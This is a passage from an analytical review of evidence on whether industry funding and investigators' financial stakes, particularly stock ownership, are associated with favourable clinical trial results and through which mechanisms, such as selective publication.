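The same gap appears in newer work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9 for favourable results in trials funded only by companies, compared with trials funded by companies and other sources. Results were favourable in 92% of the company-only trials and 80% of the mixed-funding trials, so the risk ratio is only 1.15.

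Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the association. Cochrane found that company-funded studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding (risk ratio 1.25), and found no difference in how they randomised patients, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. It concluded that the standard checklists for bias cannot account for the difference in results. Those checklists concentrate on how researchers ran a trial, so they can miss a company testing its product against a weak competitor in a well-run trial, or running three trials and publishing only one.

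Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers), which suggests that some of these studies drew conclusions more favourable than their data supported. However, *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of research on reports that make results look better than they are, pooled seven comparisons covering 1,110 studies and found spin about equally common regardless of who funded the study (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). The finding about results is firmer, and Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low.

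### Comparing like with like

All these figures compare trials that may differ in much more than who funded them. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl looked at 546 registered trials of five kinds of drug and found favourable outcomes in 85% of those with an industry sponsor, against 50% of those with a government one. But the industry trials tended to be in later phases, as reported in Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, and a drug in a later phase has passed earlier tests. A government agency that funds trials of drugs less likely to work will see more of them fail. This confounding could produce a large odds ratio without any bias.

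The same doubt applies to a pattern in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covered 509 trials from three leading medical journals. For clinical outcomes, the odds ratio for a patient doing well on the tested treatment was 1.50 in for-profit trials and 1.27 in non-profit ones. For surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as a blood test that stand in for the patient's health, the odds ratios were 3.72 and 1.62 respectively. Surrogates may make it easier for companies to exaggerate a product's benefits, or companies may be good at making drugs that improve blood test results. The trials tested different treatments, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

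Meta-analyses allow a like-for-like comparison because each one combines trials of the same treatment for the same condition. If some of those trials had company funding and some didn't, a researcher can compare the two groups' results, then average the differences across hundreds of meta-analyses. The usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks. The independently funded trials give an odds ratio of 0.80 for heart attack, and the company-funded trials give 0.72, a larger benefit. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. A ratio below 1 means that the company-funded trials found the treatment more effective.

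The ratio of odds ratios measures how large the benefit looks, whereas Bekelman's and Cochrane's figures measure how often results favour the product. A small change in the first can produce a big change in the second. For example, a trial with a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance when the true odds ratio is 0.80 has about an 82% chance when it is 0.72. So a ratio of odds ratios fairly close to 1 is compatible with Cochrane's 1.27.

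*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies comparing trials with and without commercial funding, which together covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials gave more favourable results. The interval includes 1, so funding may have made no difference. A preplanned analysis split the studies by what they had examined. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that looked only at who funded the trial, which if anything suggests less favourable results with commercial funding. It was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial.

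If that split is right, control over the trial matters more than money. This is plausible, because a company that only provides money has no means of biasing the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite the 0.88 in their guideline for trial protocols. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* is also consistent with the idea. It found that 81% of trials favoured the drug where the funder owned the data and publication rights, compared with 63% where it did not. But it covered only 82 trials, of many different drugs, and chance could account for a gap of that size. The 0.88 is also a subgroup result from a review whose overall result was null, and treating subgroup results as confirmation of what one already believed has a poor record in medicine.

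A larger project, COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), should give a better answer. It is a consortium of researchers who have pooled their data, including unpublished data. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe its database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary ratio of odds ratios is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which would mean a modest but real exaggeration of effects in commercially funded trials. This estimate comes from the largest contributor's data, about a fifth of the database, and is not the planned main analysis. The final results do not appear to have come out yet, and they will be limited because 35% of the trials did not report who funded them.

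Some people think the evidence is too thin to speak of bias. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that researchers should drop the term "funding bias". The null results deserve some weight, but not all of them are as reassuring as they look. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found that 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded trials had a positive main outcome, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly what Cochrane found across medicine, but the field was too small for a difference of that size to reach statistical significance. The best candidate for a mechanism comes from a study of psychiatric drugs.

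### The same two drugs under different funders

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials that compared the two drugs on the same standard outcomes.

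Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, opens *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) with this example. It proves little on its own, because a split at least this lopsided in Wyeth's favour would turn up about one time in eight even if funding made no difference. Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern across two whole classes of drug.

The trials came from two large meta-analyses, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics. For the first, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (2018), which covered depression in adults, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues had asked every company selling the drugs for unpublished results. Oostrom went back to the original reports to see who had paid, and ended up with 509 published trials containing 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who all receive the same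 thing). For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. An observer assigns that score, so there is some room for judgement.

The method is easiest to see with paroxetine, another antidepressant, tested against a placebo. In trials with the maker's involvement, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients in the company's trials did better on both paroxetine and the placebo.

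Oostrom's main analysis does this for every pair at once, after converting the outcomes to a common scale. In words, the equation is:

*advantage of a drug in a trial = usual advantage of that drug in that pairing + β × (1 if its maker was involved, 0 if not) + adjustments for publication period and rating scale + chance*

The quantity of interest is β. Because each drug has its own "usual advantage" in each pairing, β cannot reflect companies testing better drugs or choosing weaker comparison drugs. Oostrom found that companies do both, which is why simpler comparisons mislead. However, choosing a weak comparison drug is one way a company can tilt the evidence, and the method excludes this by design.

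β came out at 0.17 standard deviations (roughly 0.07 to 0.27), where the average advantage of an arm was 0.35. A drug therefore looked about 49% more effective when its maker was involved. It was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in the trial, from a base of 39%.

The effect was 83% of the average advantage in pairings where a company funded every trial, against 39% where the comparison was with trials that no drug company funded. This is consistent with funding causing the effect, because when two companies' drugs are compared, each company has a reason to favour its own. Adjusting for the number of years since approval reduced the estimate only to 0.14, which suggests that little of the effect comes from drugs doing unusually well in early trials, most of which companies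 fund, and then returning to normal.

Weighting each trial by its number of patients, however, lowered the estimate to 0.10, so the effect is weaker in larger trials. The result comes mainly from antidepressant trials. For antipsychotic trials alone, the estimate was 0.09 and could be zero.

### How much of the effect comes from unpublished trials

Oostrom first checked whether companies designed their trials differently. Within a pairing, sponsored trials were similar to the others in dose, length, size and how ill the patients were, and the measured differences explained only about 4% of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain (from −38% to 45%), and nobody had recorded subtler differences, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

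Which trials were published mattered more. Trials involving the drug's maker were clearly more likely to appear in a journal if the drug had done well. In other trials, this link was weak and not statistically significant. When Oostrom added results from 77 unpublished trials to the published ones, the sponsorship effect shrank by 20%.

Most unpublished trials never become visible, so Oostrom estimated how many were missing. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, about one in four (23%) had results in the sample. Counting each known unpublished trial four times cut the effect by about half. Adding enough copies of the unpublished trials to make the whole sample four times as large cut it by about 90%.

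The 90% is less certain than the 20%, which rests only on trials whose results have been seen. Oostrom reached the 90% by counting each of the 77 trials 19 times and assuming that the unseen trials resemble them, which Oostrom calls a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Some of the missing trials may have stopped early or never started, and so have no results to hide. Selective publication seems to explain a substantial part of the effect and could explain most of it. This is the sort of mechanism Roig-Loscertales finds missing, but it does not necessarily make any individual trial biased, since every published trial could be sound.

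If hidden trials are the problem, making researchers register their trials before enrolling patients should help, because a registered trial is harder to hide. A group of leading medical journals made this a condition of publication in 2005. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. The effect was about zero among trials on the American registry, but these made up only 12% of the sample, and the evidence that registered and unregistered trials differ is weaker. Registration probably explains some of the drop after 2005, but Oostrom doesn't claim to know how much, because a 2007 American law also required researchers to report results and people became less tolerant of secrecy in the same years. Oostrom estimates that only about a quarter of registered trials report their results even now.

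### What the funding evidence says about individual investigators

Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, if an author worked for the maker or declared a tie to it, or if the data came from the maker's website. The effect therefore mixes company funding with personal ties. When Oostrom stopped counting declared ties, the effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, so those ties were not producing the main result. This comparison does not measure the effect of a tie by itself, and it groups shareholders with people who once gave a paid lecture.

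The publication finding is more informative. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that companies control most of the trials they initiate, often through contracts with the investigators, and that sponsors have restricted what investigators may publish. If a large part of the funding effect comes from trials that companies chose not to publish, stopping investigators from owning shares would not reduce that part. But a founder who tests her own company's only product may decide both how to run the trial and whether to publish it. Oostrom's sample probably contains few such founders, since it consists mostly of trials of drugs already on the market, many of them from very large companies.

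## Do investigators' own stakes predict favourable results once funding is counted?

Trials are more likely to favour a drug when the investigators have personal financial ties to its maker. In the best-known comparison, this held even after the researchers adjusted for who funded the trial. The evidence on shares is much weaker. Only one large study clearly links stock, separately from other ties, to favourable results, and many of the shareholders in it were probably company employees.

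Lundh and Bero (2017) suggested in *The ties that bind* that earlier research on personal ties had produced conflicting answers partly because these ties overlap with company funding. Separating their effects requires trials that have one without the other.

### 195 drug trials

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined a random sample of drug trials that leading clinical journals published in 2013. It treated each report's first and last authors as the principal investigators, since they usually make the main decisions. An investigator had a tie if the drug's manufacturer had paid them personally, in fees, travel, salary or stock, or if they held a patent related to the trial. Research grants didn't count, because they go to institutions.

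In addition to using the authors' declarations, the researchers searched each investigator's other publications, Google, American patent records and a list of payments to doctors kept by the news organisation ProPublica. Of the 397 investigators, 197 had declared a tie, and the search found ties for 34 more.

Ahn and colleagues used the usual definition of a favourable result, except for trials designed only to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. They counted those as favourable if the new drug was not significantly worse, which is a lenient test because a small trial can easily miss a real disadvantage. Because investigators in 95% of these trials had ties, the lenient test could exaggerate the overall association, but only about one trial in nine was of this type.

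| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials whose investigators had a tie | 103 | 29 | 132 |
| Trials whose investigators had none | 33 | 30 | 63 |

The odds ratio is (103 / 29) / (33 / 30) = 3.23, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.1. Results were favourable in 78% of the trials with a tie and 52% of those without one, so they were about 1.5 times as frequent in trials with a tie.

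Adjusting for company funding raised the odds ratio slightly, to 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7). It could rise because company funding did not predict favourable results after accounting for investigators' ties, which is surprising because Cochrane found an association between the two across medicine. Adjusting also for the trial's phase, size, specialty, comparator, blinding and several other features gave an odds ratio of 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9).

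The adjustment for funding relies mainly on the roughly 40 of 195 trials that had either investigator ties or company funding, but not both. Investigators had ties in 84% of the company-funded trials and 31% of the others, which leaves about 22 company-funded trials without a tie and 19 other trials with one. When Ahn and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, using only declared ties, the odds ratio for a favourable result was 3.36 (1.2 to 9.8) with company funding and 2.53 (0.42 to 15) without it. The second interval is too wide to show whether ties predict favourable results in trials without company funding.

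### Company-run trials and academic trials with company money

Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators' Financial Ties Come Under Close Scrutiny* (2017) reports that Lundh and Bero objected in an editorial that Ahn and colleagues had grouped trials run by companies with independent academic trials that had received some industry funding. Adjusting for such a broad category may leave much of the company's influence unaccounted for.

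An invented example shows how. Suppose that ties have no effect at all, and that 150 trials count as company-funded.

| | Trials | With a tie | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the company | 100 | 90 | 80% |
| Run by academics with some company money | 50 | 20 | 50% |

Results are favourable in 82 of the 110 trials with a tie (75%) and 23 of the 40 without one (58%). The odds ratio is about 2.2, even though a tie makes no difference in either row. This is because investigators with ties are more common in the trials that the company controls. An analyst who knows only that all 150 trials had company funding can't adjust for this difference.

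Only a more extreme split than the one in the example could produce the 3.36 that Ahn and colleagues found among company-funded trials, but such a split is possible. The evidence that control over a trial matters more than company money strengthens the objection. The finding is still influential, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite it in the 2025 guideline for trial protocols.

### The study that singles out stock

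Ahn and colleagues can't say much about equity, because only 41 of their 397 investigators (10%) held stock and the analysis combined them with investigators who had other ties. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) analysed each type of tie separately in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*. They used 509 trials published between January 2013 and September 2015 in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, the same trials used in the earlier comparison of clinical and surrogate outcomes. Each trial compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, and a favourable result was defined in the usual way.

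One researcher judged each trial's result before looking at its funding and its authors' ties, and the other checked the data. They identified ties from the authors' declarations and counted those of any author, not only the first or last.

| Tie of any author | Trials | Share favourable | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 81 | 75% | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
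| Employment | 126 | 65% | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| Grant | 182 | 57% | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| Personal fee | 200 | 55% | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
| Royalties | 8 | 38% | 0.71 | Not in the final model |

Results were favourable in 61 of the 81 trials in which an investigator held stock (75%) and in 172 of the 428 other trials (40%). The adjusted figures come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each financial tie among trials that are alike in funding and in the other ties. After this adjustment, stock was the only tie that still predicted a favourable result, and funding did not predict one.

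Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado tested 11 factors, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large effect by chance. The confidence interval for stock implies a probability of about 0.002 of seeing so large an effect by chance, which is small enough to remain significant after correcting for 11 tests.

The paper mistakenly gives an odds ratio of 2.51 for favourable results in trials with mixed funding compared with non-profit ones. By its own counts, 40% of the mixed trials and 38% of the non-profit trials were favourable, which makes the odds ratio about 1.09. The 2.51 matches a comparison of company-funded trials with mixed ones, so someone probably mislabelled a row. The adjusted figures for funding may have the same problem. The figure for stock should be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on which type of funding is the baseline.

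### Whose stock was it?

Authors declared stock in 74 of the 148 trials funded only by companies, 7 of the 117 with mixed funding and none of the 244 with non-profit funding. Because almost all the trials with declared stock were funded only by companies, the useful comparison is between trials in that group with and without declared stock.

The published counts imply that between 54 and 61 of the 74 company-funded trials whose investigators held stock had favourable results (73% to 82%), compared with 32 to 39 of the 74 company-funded trials whose investigators did not (43% to 53%). Even the smallest possible gap, 20 percentage points, is larger than chance would usually produce, so company funding alone can't explain the association between stock and favourable results.

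The company's closer involvement might explain it. Of the 148 company-funded trials, 113 (76%) had an author who worked for the company. Companies often pay their staff partly in stock, and a single employee with a few shares was enough to put a trial in the stock group. Given these totals, at least 39 of the 74 trials with stock also had an employee among the authors, and the real number is probably much larger.

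The adjusted odds ratio of 0.79 for employment doesn't rule this out, because its interval runs from a large reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. If most of the shareholders were employees, the regression was largely comparing companies whose staff declared stock with companies whose staff didn't. Those companies may differ in size, stock exchange listing and the products they test. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution because the ties overlap.

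They also didn't adjust for the number of patients or for whether the outcome was a surrogate. Large trials are more likely to reach statistical significance, and they usually have more authors, so they are also more likely to include a shareholder.

Rattinger and Bero (2009), in *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, examined 61 trials that compared the diabetes drugs pioglitazone or rosiglitazone with a placebo or another treatment. A favourable result usually meant significantly better control of blood sugar. Results were favourable in 22 of the 26 trials whose corresponding author, who handles enquiries, had disclosed a tie to the drug's maker, and in 20 of the 35 others, an odds ratio of 4.12 (1.05 to 19.53).

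But 15 of those 26 authors worked for the company, and all 15 of their trials were favourable. Without them, 7 of the 11 remaining trials with ties were favourable (64%), compared with 20 of the other 35 (57%), and with only 11 trials in one group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The comparator made a much bigger difference than the remaining ties. Results were favourable in 27 of 28 trials against a placebo but only 15 of 33 against another drug, so if the employees mostly ran placebo trials, that would explain much of their perfect record. Rattinger and Bero had too few trials to adjust for any of this, and 24 of the reports didn't disclose their funding.

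Company authorship also predicts favourable conclusions in more recent and more prominent trials. Among the company-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, those with industry-affiliated authors had 2.9 times the odds of a conclusion favouring the sponsor (1.5 to 5.6).

### Results from other samples

Several older studies also linked ties to favourable results, but most adjusted for funding poorly or not at all. Friedman and Richter's *Relationship between Conflicts of Interest and Research Results* (2004) examined all 398 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA published in 2001. Among studies of treatments, the odds ratio for positive findings when authors had a conflict of interest was 2.35 (1.08 to 5.09), and among drug studies alone 2.64 (1.09 to 6.39). These figures are adjusted for sample size,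 study design and the authors' country, but not for funding.

In *Industry Sponsorship and Financial Conflict of Interest* (2005), Perlis and colleagues examined 162 double-blind psychiatric trials comparing a drug with a placebo. They identified authors' financial ties from published disclosures and counted authors whose address was a drug company's office as employees. The drug was more likely to beat the placebo when an author had a tie, with an odds ratio of 4.9 (1.9 to 12.7). Among company-funded trials, the odds ratio for ties was 8.4 (2.6 to 27.3), while the odds ratio for company funding by itself was 1.5 (0.7 to 3.4). Ties made no significant difference among trials without company funding.

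Trial size could account for much of what looks like a strong effect of ties, separate from funding. Perlis and colleagues drew the 162 trials from a set of 397 psychiatric trials, in which those with ties had a median of 69 patients taking the study drug, compared with 22 in those without. If a drug has a moderate benefit (0.4 standard deviations), a trial with 69 patients in each group has about a 65% chance of detecting it, compared with about 25% for a trial with 22 in each group. That difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 5. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for trial size, which is one reason to trust their estimate more.

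Orthopaedics is one of the few fields where royalties can be compared with stock options, because surgeons often receive royalties on implants. Three surgeons graded the findings in all 519 abstracts of talks at the 2001 and 2002 meetings of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Findings were positive in all 29 abstracts whose authors held stock options, compared with 85% of the rest. They were also positive in 60 of the 61 abstracts whose authors received royalties, compared with 88% of the rest. Grants and institutional funding made no significant difference.

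When the researchers analysed the ties together, royalties and consulting or employment still predicted positive findings, but stock options did not. This is weak evidence against an effect of options, because they never occurred alongside a negative finding. A standard regression can't estimate an effect in that situation, and its significance test becomes unreliable. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the number of positive abstracts ranges from 423 to 456 depending on the type of tie, even though each count covers the same 494 abstracts.

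Newer orthopaedic reviews disagree even about whether there is an association. Healio's *Financial conflicts, industry funding associated with favorable conclusions in TJA studies* (2024) describes a review of 43 articles on technologies for joint replacement. Conclusions were favourable in 26 of the 33 articles with a conflicted author and in 3 of the other 10. The reported odds ratio of 13.5 was for having either a conflict or company funding, so it doesn't separate the two. *Funding has no effect on clinical outcomes of total joint arthroplasty* (2022), which also covered robotic and similar technologies, found no significant association with either conflicts or funding.

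### Two samples in which ties made no difference

The clearest negative result comes from a review of 550 cardiovascular articles that three leading journals published between January 2000 and April 2008. Articles counted as having a tie if their authors declared stock, employment, consulting or membership of a company's roster of paid speakers. Results were favourable in 60.5% of the articles with a tie and 59.5% of those without. The odds ratio was 1.04, and adjusting for other factors didn't change the conclusion.

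A small sample can't explain the difference, because the counts give an interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 for the odds ratio, well below 3.57. The trials or the disclosures must have differed in some way. The researchers found no effect of company funding either, so major heart trials of that period may have been an exception to the usual pattern for both funding and investigators' own stakes.

However, Riaz, Khan and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Trials*, found an association between investigators' conflicts and favourable results in the same field. They examined 114 phase 2 and phase 3 trials spanning about a decade. In 66 of them, at least half of the investigators had declared a conflict, and 54 of those (82%) had favourable results. In 25 trials, at least one investigator reported a stake in the industry, and 23 of those were favourable. This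 count is among the few direct data on equity, but by itself it doesn't account for who funded the trials.

*Association of author's financial conflict of interest with characteristics and outcome* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) examined 146 rheumatoid arthritis drug trials from three two-year periods between 2002 and 2011. In 28 of them, authors disclosed stock. Among the trials whose outcomes could be compared, results were positive in 50 of the 73 with any financial tie (68.5%) and 36 of the 52 with none (69.2%). But after adjustment, authors' consulting fees and honoraria predicted a positive result, with an odds ratio of 3.24 (1.06 to 9.88).

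### How many ties stay hidden

Undisclosed ties make it harder to detect a real effect. If some authors with ties don't disclose them, their trials are counted as having none, and the two groups look more alike. Suppose 78% of trials with ties are favourable and 52% of those without, as in Ahn and colleagues' sample. If a fifth of the apparently untied trials have an undisclosed tie, their favourable share rises to about 57%, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 21.

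Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that under-reporting of ties may be why earlier research hadn't linked stock to favourable results. Ahn and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their adjusted odds ratio was 2.94 with declared ties alone and 3.57 when they added the hidden ties they had found. Under-reporting probably also weakened the comparison of cardiovascular articles, which appeared before journals introduced a standard disclosure form in 2009. But it can't fully explain that result, because about 96% of the apparently untied articles would need a hidden tie to shrink a gap of 26 points to 1.

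Since 2013 the United States has recorded payments from drug and device makers to doctors in a public database, Open Payments, which researchers can use to check what authors declare. The results of these checks depend heavily on what counts as a failure to disclose.

Mesa, in *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments*, describes an analysis of 62 trial reports from JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017, in which 81% of authors failed to disclose payments. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who wrote about a surgical implant, 101 (40%) of whom had declared no conflict despite receiving payments. Many of the undeclared sums were small, and 54 of the doctors who declared nothing had received between $100 and $1,000.

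Gesel, Baraldi and colleagues (2025), in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest among physician-authors in leading US psychiatry journals*, measured nondisclosure in dollars rather than by number of authors. Companies had paid 27 authors $4.54 million over three years, and the authors did not disclose 14% of it. Randomised-trial authors received 96% of the undisclosed money. Most of that money was for research, though, and Gesel and colleagues counted every undeclared payment, whether or not it related to the article.

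Other researchers used Open Payments to test whether ties predicted favourable articles. Clinicians rated how favourably 590 medical and surgical articles presented the products they discussed, without knowing who had written the articles or who had paid the authors. They gave favourable ratings 74% of the time when an author had a tie and 62% of the time when none did, a risk ratio of 1.19 (1.10 to 1.29). Articles whose authors had not disclosed a tie got favourable ratings 73% of the time, so disclosure seems to have made little difference.

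The amount of money had no significant effect after adjustment, and it did not matter whether the company that paid made the product or a competing one. Both should have mattered if payments directly bought favourable articles.

Open Payments is much less useful for finding equity than for finding fees. Companies must report doctors' ownership stakes in them, but the law exempts publicly traded shares. For example, the database can include a $50 lunch that a publicly traded drug company bought for a doctor but omit the doctor's $50,000 of stock in that company.

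Information that trial authors disclose about their conflicts of interest often fails to reach the people who combine trials. Faltinsen, Todorovac and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Role of Funders and Authors*, picked one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews. Only 25 of the reviews reported the trial authors' conflicts of interest. The main trial report gave this information for 38 more trials. Searching registries and other sources took an average of about 22 minutes per trial and added information for 13 trials.

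### Why the studies pick out different ties

The three analyses that tested several types of tie disagree about which ones are associated with favourable results. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found an association only with stock, Khan and colleagues reported one with fees, and the orthopaedic researchers found one with royalties and with consulting or employment. Stock and royalties gain value after a good result, but fees usually don't, so no single theory about incentives fits all three results.

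A likely reason is that different kinds of tie often occur together. The same company may employ one author, pay another to give talks and grant stock to a third. When nearly every trial with one kind of tie also has the others, a regression has only a few trials that can show which tie matters, so slightly different samples can produce different answers. This problem weakens all three analyses, but it has less effect on the finding that trials with some kind of tie are more favourable.

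The share of favourable results also limits the difference a study can detect. If 85% of results are positive without a tie, as in the orthopaedic abstracts, the risk ratio can reach only about 1.2, even if every result with a tie is positive. In Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's trials, 40% of results were favourable without stock ownership, which left much more room for a difference.

### What is known about equity

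In most of the data, equity appears to go with favourable results. Results were favourable in 61 of 81 trials in the leading general journals, 23 of 25 cardiovascular trials and all 29 orthopaedic abstracts. The rheumatoid arthritis trials are the main exception. But only the general-journal figure comes with a convincing comparison that accounts for funding, and the investigators with equity in those trials were probably largely company employees.

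None of these studies measures how the result changes with the size of the stake. They count a founder who owns 30% of a company the same as an employee who owns a few hundred dollars of stock, although the founder may stand to gain thousands of times as much. Such founders are probably as rare in these samples as in Oostrom's.

The available data support a fairly confident claim that company-funded trials are more often favourable when their authors declare stock. They support only a guess about trials run at a university by an academic who owns part of the company. A larger stake could produce a larger bias or attract closer supervision, but nobody has measured either effect.

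Employment may also become less important as a competing explanation. According to the limbic's *Under the influence?*, fewer leading authors on cancer trials now work for the companies involved, while more have advisory roles or receive honoraria. The researchers behind that finding said studies are still needed to determine whether such ties predict trial results.

Comparing similar trials within meta-analyses would be a better test than any of these, but the COMFIT project by Nejstgaard and colleagues groups trials by who funded them, not by what their investigators owned.

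## Do stakes distort trials, or do investors back better products?

Favourable results are more common when investigators have a financial tie to the product's maker, but the tie may not be the cause. A stake may influence how investigators design, run or report a trial, but investigators may also acquire stakes in products they have good reason to think will work. Or the trials may differ in other ways, such as being larger or in a later phase, that make favourable results more likely whoever runs them.

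There is good evidence that company funding influences reported trial results, mostly by affecting which ones get published, though companies also improve their record honestly by dropping weak drugs early. For investigators' own equity, nobody has separated the three explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

An inventor who founds a company has usually seen the product work in animals or in a few patients, and knows more about it than almost anyone else. Investors study the evidence before putting money in. If founders and investors judge well, their products should succeed more often than others, and unbiased trials will show it.

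| Explanation | When people without a stake test the same product | After adjusting for phase, size and field |
|---|---|---|
| The stake changes the trial | It looks worse | The gap remains |
| Investigators back better products | It looks just as good | The gap remains |
| The trials differ in other ways | It looks just as good in a similar trial | The gap shrinks or disappears |

Statistical adjustment can test only whether the trials differ. The association that Ahn and colleagues found remained after adjustment for phase, size and specialty, but it could still reflect better drugs. Ruling that out requires comparing tests of the same product.

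The explanations can also combine. An investigator convinced that a drug works may, for that reason, both buy shares and interpret ambiguous results favorably. The drug would then look better in that investigator's trials than in other people's, but selling the shares wouldn't remove the bias, because the belief would remain.

### Where a stake can act without fraud

Suppose a founder is testing her company's drug for preventing heart attacks. She has to choose a comparator and its dose. A low dose of a rival drug makes her own look more effective, while a high dose causes more side effects and so makes her own look gentler. She also decides who is eligible. Excluding frail patients and those with kidney problems will probably reduce the number of harms, and there are good safety reasons for doing it.

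Next she chooses the main outcome, which could be heart attacks alone or heart attacks combined with strokes or hospital stays. Choosing it after seeing the data is risky even for an honest researcher. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the arithmetic for four separate measures, each tested at the usual 5% level. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. About half of those false positives would favour the founder's drug.

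During a drug trial, someone must decide whether each patient with chest pain and a slightly abnormal blood test has had a heart attack. The invented trial below has 500 patients in each group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| | Heart attacks, drug | Heart attacks, placebo | p-value |
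|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 43 | 60 | 0.077 |
| After reclassifying three borderline cases | 40 | 60 | 0.035 |

Dismissing three of the drug group's heart attacks changes the estimated benefit only slightly, from 28% fewer heart attacks to 33% fewer, but it turns the trial from unfavourable to favourable. Each dismissal could be defensible. Blinding protects well against biased dismissals. If an assessor who didn't know the groups had dismissed three of the 103 heart attacks at random, all three would have come from the drug group only about 7% of the time. Cochrane found that company-funded trials tend to have better blinding than others, so biased dismissals are probably not the main way company money affects results.

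Investigators also judge which harms to attribute to the drug, and the reporting of harms was central to the dispute over Infuse, Medtronic's bone-graft product. The choice of when to stop a trial can also distort its result. If the founder could check the results five times during the trial and stop as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, a useless drug would appear to differ from placebo about 14% of the time.

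Analysis and wording leave even more room for distortion. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. A single journal article pooled the trials and replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. It reported the significant pooled result in the abstract, while the separate, nonsignificant results began on the fifth page of the results section. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant, since Turner and colleagues got a p-value of 0.27 when they combined the trials using the original method.

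Many statisticians prefer the method the article used, so nobody had to do anything that would look improper on its own. P-hacking means using whatever technique turns a nonsignificant result into a significant one. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of such techniques, places them in a grey area between good practice and misconduct and notes that researchers are often not fully aware of the consequences.

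The founder's last decision is whether to publish at all.

### Switched outcomes explain little

Jones, Misemer and colleagues (2018) tested one of these routes in *Primary outcome switching among drug trials with and without principal investigator financial ties to industry*. For 192 of the 195 trials in Ahn and colleagues' sample, they compared the published main outcome with the one in the public registry. If investigators with ties were swapping disappointing outcomes for better ones, their papers should match the registry less often.

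Investigators registered a clear main outcome in time and then reported that same outcome in 48% of the trials with ties, compared with 23% of the trials without ties. Much of this difference arose because trials with ties were newer. After adjustment for start date and trial size, the odds ratio was 2.12 (0.998 to 4.50).

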